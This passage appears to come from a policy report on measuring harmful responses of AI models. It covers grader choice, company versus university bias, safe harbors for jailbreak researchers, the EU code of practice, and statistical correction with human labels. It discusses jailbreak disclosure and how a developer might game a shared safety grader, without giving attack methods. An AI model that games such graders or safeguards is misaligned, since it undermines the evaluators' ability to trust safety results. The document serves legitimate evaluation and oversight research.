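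Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that develop models. One company employee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies left out environmental costs to avoid looking bad. But interviewees described harmful content as a high priority because it could damage a company's reputation, and developers and outsiders covered it more consistently than any other topic. Selective reporting may therefore be less severe for harmful responses than for other topics, though a company can still choose which scores to publish.

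Outsiders have incentives too. Cisco sells AI security tools, and its post about R1 recommends that businesses use third-party guardrails. University researchers have a better paper if the new attack they propose works or the defense they propose keeps the success rate of attacks low. These incentives don't show that anyone distorted a result. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) likewise counts an academic's company affiliation as a conflict of interest whether or not the academic acts on it.

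*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of computer science faculty have at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. The outside test of R1 was a joint project between a company and a university. Researchers who sorted papers into "laboratory" and "university" would have to decide where such work belongs, and could get a different result with each rule they tried.

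Company and university findings can differ because the two groups study different topics, even without any bias or grading error. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 383 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies with 795 from six US universities, all published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while most of the work on ethics and bias came from universities. After the researchers divided credit among coauthors' institutions, universities had 53 papers on misinformation and companies had eight.

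Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 2% of prompts about weapons and 20% of prompts about misinformation. A company whose test set is 80% weapons and 20% misinformation would report an overall harmful response rate of 5.6%, while a university with the opposite mix would report 16.4%. Both figures would be correct. The gap comes from the mix of prompts, so giving the university the company's evaluator would not close it.

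Strauss and colleagues did not examine which evaluators the papers used, and they left out companies' system cards. Their study supports the claim that companies and universities investigate different questions, but it cannot show whether their findings differ when they study the same question.

The same study found some evidence that companies and universities both published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. Companies may be withholding work for competitive reasons, but they sometimes publish unflattering results. DeepSeek disclosed R1's 65% harmful rate, and OpenAI reported its grader's mistakes and the weaker results of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

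Published results can also be hard to reproduce for reasons other than a split between laboratories and universities. Maple and colleagues could not always match the success rates originally reported for the attacks they used in the MLCommons benchmark. They point to differences in how studies define and judge success. Authors may also have published their strongest results, but a failed reproduction alone cannot show that.

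### Which direction would a bias run?

If access terms bias university results by affecting which evaluators they use, the best guess is that universities report more harm than laboratories. Because some graders are private and hosted judges cost money, universities tend to use downloadable evaluators, and some popular ones, such as WildGuard, flag a lot of text. A company can also adjust a private grader to its own policies and to the way its models refuse, which should reduce false alarms.

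That prediction is very weak. The HarmBench classifier and Granite Guardian are both free to download, but the HarmBench classifier flagged far fewer of Biroli's responses. OpenAI's private grader raised false alarms even on OpenAI's own models. Nguyen and colleagues found that the strictest evaluator can also change with the type of attack. The choice of grader within each group could easily matter more than any average difference between groups. For example, in one set of responses in *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), the share counted as full compliance varied more than 20-fold between graders, even excluding one that found none.

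A bias would also affect some kinds of findings more than others. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) replaced its GPT judge with a stricter one and regraded stored responses. For one model and attack, the success rates in two test conditions fell from 79% and 32% to 68% and 21%, but the difference between them stayed at 47 points. If an evaluator's error rates are similar in both conditions, a university study that uses it to compare them may therefore agree with a company's findings about which condition is safer, even if the absolute rates differ.

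Finding that universities usually report more harm would not be enough to blame access terms. Several other explanations predict the same thing:

- Companies may report results for a model behind its safeguards, while universities test downloaded weights without them.
- University papers about attacks may make more attempts per prompt.
- Companies may hold back bad results, and academics may hold back attacks that failed.

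Deployment can also change a score in ways that have little to do with safeguards. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models inside software that splits a task into pieces and combines the answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the models scored between 1 and 38 points lower with this software than without it. A university that tests a model on its own could therefore report a better score than a company that tests a complex product.

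Regrading both sets of responses with one accurate evaluator could show whether different evaluators caused the gap. The gap should shrink if they did, and most of it should remain if the cause was safeguards, topics or attack effort. Even if the gap disappeared, that would not show that access terms were responsible unless the university had wanted to use the laboratory's evaluator and the terms had prevented it.

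## Which remedies have been proposed, and would they reach the evaluators?

Most proposals to protect researchers would help people who test a company's model but do little for people who use that model as a judge. Researchers can solve part of the problem without new permission by sharing their graded responses and having people check a sample of the labels.

Four remedies depend on providers or regulators. One of them is the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models.

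| Remedy | Covers testing the provider's model? | Covers using that model as a judge? | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor | Yes | Only if the study is about the judge itself | Partial |
| "Research Use" addendum | Yes | Probably, depending on the wording | Proposed in January 2026 |
| Research credits | Pay for it, under the usual terms | Pay for it, under the usual terms | OpenAI and Anthropic |
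| EU code of practice | Yes, for selected outside testers | No | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others, but not Meta |

### Safe harbors for people who test models

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue over good-faith research. The company would treat such research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorized computer access, and waive any of its own terms that forbid the research. The second, a technical safe harbor, protects researchers' accounts. The company would try not to penalize good-faith researchers, offer a transparent appeals process and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and keep details of the flaws confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

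The protection that Longpre and colleagues propose depends on what people do, so anyone who breaks the law or the disclosure rules loses it, even if they claim to be a researcher. They also object to companies deciding alone what counts as good faith, as Meta and Anthropic did at the time. To protect researchers' accounts, they suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, give them traceable access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's social media data.

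The proposal covers "investigation into behavior of the AI system", which includes jailbreaking Claude. A group that asks Claude to grade another model's responses is using Claude as a tool, so it probably would not qualify unless it was studying Claude's grading errors. This gap matters because asking hosted models to judge harmful text often led to account suspensions, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The technical safe harbor would still help a lab that uses one account for both attacks and grading.

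Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by some of the same researchers, repeated the call and found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter in support. In 2024, the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for Congress to write a safe harbor into law.

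In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action and exempt researchers from some of their terms. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a company also should not decide on its own whether someone acted in good faith, and cannot withdraw the protection retroactively.

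HackerOne's version of the safe harbor applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a university attacks one company's chatbot and uses Claude to score every attempt, that company's safe harbor might protect the attack, but it could not excuse a breach of Anthropic's terms. Adopting the safe harbor also does not change the scope of a company's reporting program, so a program that excludes jailbreaks can continue to do so.

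Some companies' own policies are narrower still. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its policy on security vulnerabilities and directs people to separate channels for safety problems. Its *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes general bypasses of its content rules that have no demonstrable safety or abuse impact. IBM (2025) defines good-faith research as investigating a "security flaw or vulnerability". Researchers who use IBM's Granite Guardian as an evaluator hardly need the policy's protection, because they can run the model locally under Apache 2.0.

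Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that, as of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies require researchers to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, responses and findings, so participants cannot publish the responses for others to regrade. Anthropic's program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 has no such agreement, and researchers may publish after coordinating the timing with the company.

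### What the EU code requires

The EU code of practice goes further than most company policies. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers give "an adequate number" of independent testers free access to their most capable model on the market, as well as access to the version with the fewest safeguards. This could remove an important barrier for universities, which can usually test a hosted model only with its safety classifiers switched on. The requirement does not apply to models that qualify as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one, and each developer selects its testers by criteria that it publishes.

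Developers also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or for publishing the results if the testers meet five conditions. For example, testers must not intentionally disrupt the service or pose a significant risk to public safety. A developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days after learning of a finding.

The code is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed.

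Access under the code is for monitoring the risks of the developer's own model. A version of that model without safeguards might make a good judge, because it would rarely refuse to read harmful text. But using it to grade another company's responses would probably fall outside the purpose of the access, so the promise of no retaliation probably wouldn't protect the tester.

The code does let regulators see how companies grade their models. Developers must tell the EU's AI Office how they scored each relevant test and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Five samples reveal little about a grader, since a grader that was wrong 45% of the time would still get all five right about one time in 20. But the AI Office can ask for a larger sample and could grade it with its own evaluator. Since August 2026, the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing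 Act* (2026) has set out how the Commission obtains access to models and appoints independent experts. An academic might serve as one of those experts, but would be working on the Commission's evaluation rather than a university study.

### A research addendum and free credits

Davidson and colleagues propose a standard addendum to providers' terms that would permit genuine research, including research on sensitive topics, with "appropriate ethical oversight". They suggest modeling it on existing academic licenses for commercial software and datasets, and want policymakers and universities to press for it. They do not name a provider that has agreed.

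Because the addendum would permit research in general, it could cover using a model as a judge as well as studying it as a target. But if it only said that researchers may submit harmful text for grading, it would still be unclear whether they could train a small classifier on the grades or release that classifier with their paper. Providers have a commercial reason to resist a broad exception, since outputs from their models can help competitors. An addendum could address that concern by allowing only classifiers that output safety labels.

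Ethical oversight could also slow studies. University ethics boards mainly review research on people, and some would have little experience with studies that involve only chatbots. Even a well-drafted addendum would not change the price of the judge, and the provider could still block requests automatically or retire the model.

Credits lower the price of access but don't change its terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists an Anthropic program that gave safety researchers $1,000 in credits, and sometimes more, under Anthropic's standard usage policies. The institute found no program supporting outside safety research at Meta or DeepSeek.

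Access programs can also make researchers less independent. Longpre and colleagues describe applicants who never heard back and a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees improved the chances of admission. A group that hopes to renew its credits may hesitate to publish an unflattering result. An outside body that approved applications would reduce that pressure, though the company would still decide how many credits to give. OpenAI keeps closer control over its network of outside testers. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI selects the members and commissions their work, which takes some of them only five to 10 hours a year.

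### What researchers can do without a new contract

A guard model licensed under Apache 2.0 avoids most contractual problems, because a university can train another classifier on the model's labels and share the result, and no provider can close the university's account. The model may still be a worse judge than a paid one, as Zhang and colleagues concluded about WildGuard.

Publishing the graded responses lets others apply a better evaluator later. The files are small, about 10 megabytes for 5,000 responses of 500 tokens each. To be useful, they need to include the prompt and the exact text the evaluator read, since truncating a response or hiding the model's reasoning can change its label. They should also include every verdict, the evaluator's version and instructions, and any threshold used to turn a score into a label. With the original verdicts, later researchers can measure the evaluator's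 errors on those responses even after the provider has shut it down.

Universities that publish responses face the same risks of misuse and privacy loss as companies. They can withhold a dangerous response, report its label and share the text with vetted researchers. A nondisclosure agreement can prohibit publication altogether. A university that attacks a downloadable model with invented prompts doesn't need such an agreement and doesn't put real users' privacy at risk.

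Reporting results under two evaluators shows readers whether a conclusion depends on the choice between them. One of the two should be downloadable so that others can repeat at least half of the analysis. Authors could still pick a pair that favors their conclusion after seeing the results, but naming both evaluators before the study begins would guard against this.

Two evaluators can make the same mistakes, so the true rate may lie outside the range between their results. On one of Mu's datasets, for example, three evaluators all gave higher rates than the human labels did. It is more informative to report how many responses both evaluators flagged, how many only one flagged, and how many both passed. People can then label a sample from each group.

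### Correcting a rate with 200 human labels

Suppose a university grades 5,000 responses with a free guard model, which flags 1,000 of them, so the measured harm rate is 20%. People who know the study's definition of harm then read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses, chosen at random, without seeing how the guard model classified them.

| Guard's verdict | Responses | Harmful, of 100 labeled | Estimated harmful responses |
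|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 60 | 600 |
| Passed | 4,000 | 5 | 200 |

The estimated total is 800 harmful responses, so the corrected rate is 16%. This method does not need the evaluator's published error rates, which may have been measured on very different responses. It also avoids the division that can make the standard correction unstable.

The margin of error depends on the share of responses in each group (w), the share of labeled responses that people found harmful (h) and the number labeled (n). Each group contributes w² × h × (1 − h)/n to the variance:

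0.2² × 0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.8² × 0.05 × 0.95/100 = 0.0004

The square root is 0.02, or two percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 3.9 points, so the true rate is probably between about 12% and 20%. About three quarters of the variance comes from the responses the guard passed, because that group is four times as large. The formula is only approximate, since people found just five harmful responses in that group. An exact calculation puts the harmful share of the passed responses between 1.6% and 11.3%, so the upper end of the overall range could be somewhat higher than 20%.

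If the same people had ignored the guard and labeled 200 responses chosen at random from the whole study, the margin would have been 5.1 points. They would have needed about 336 random labels to match the 3.9 points. Even an evaluator that is wrong about 40% of its flags can therefore save labeling work.

At the rate Souly and colleagues paid, 200 labels cost about $370. Halving the margin of error takes 800 labels, which cost about $1,470. Comparing models may require the larger sample. If two models each have a margin of 3.9 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 5.5 points, which is too wide to establish that a model with a corrected rate of 13% is safer than one with 16%.

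Correction makes restricted access less damaging, because a group that cannot use the best evaluator can still estimate the overall rate of harmful responses without the bias of the evaluator it does use. It does not identify which of the 4,800 unread responses are harmful, and it is too slow for an attack method that needs a verdict after every attempt. The labelers also have to read unpleasant text, and if their definition of harm differs from the study's, the correction will introduce a new bias.

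### Could a trusted body run a private evaluator?

A university cannot use any of these methods to learn how a company's private grader would have scored its responses. A trusted body could find out if the company gave it a copy of the grader or a restricted connection to it. The university would submit its stored responses, and the body would run the grader on them and return the results. In the hypothetical comparison between a laboratory's 4% and a university's 22%, this would supply the missing 15%, which separates the effect of the evaluator from the effect of the responses.

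The body would have to prevent gaming. If it returned a label for every response, a developer could submit thousands of responses and train a model to imitate the grader. Returning only the overall rate would be safer, but someone could still submit the same batch twice with one response changed and infer that response's label from the difference. The body could accept only completed studies, set a minimum batch size and limit repeat submissions. It could also have people label a sample privately and publish the grader's error rates on that batch.

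In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that giving outside testers access to safety classifiers can reveal weaknesses that would help attackers if the information leaked. They also expect the arrangements to take up company staff's time. Their suggested safeguards include confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, records of what each tester did, and a single coordinator at the company. They think the risks are probably manageable, since other industries already give auditors access to sensitive information.

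Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for testing a model's dangerous capabilities, ranging from sending queries to examining and retraining the model. A grading service would need only the lowest level, because the university would never see the grader's weights or instructions. If the university's responses were also sensitive, the service could use a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that processes data without exposing it to either side. Charnock and colleagues note that current enclaves require all parties to be online at once and that privacy tools need to become more efficient for large computations.

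Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a related institution, a clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports, grade their severity and tell every affected company. It would use one standard rubric, and outside specialists would check the most serious responses. The shared rubric would make results from different companies easier to compare, but it would not show how far a company's own grader departs from the standard. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports to a long-established center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. The tool is at an early stage, and companies can choose whether to take part.

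A clearinghouse could also depend too much on the companies it serves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want all frontier developers to contribute to the rubric and the participating ones to pay for the rewards. They would have the clearinghouse publish how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each company takes to fix them, which would make lenient treatment harder to hide. A body that ran private graders would also need the right to keep the version of the grader that produced each published score. Otherwise a company could replace its grader before anyone had checked it.
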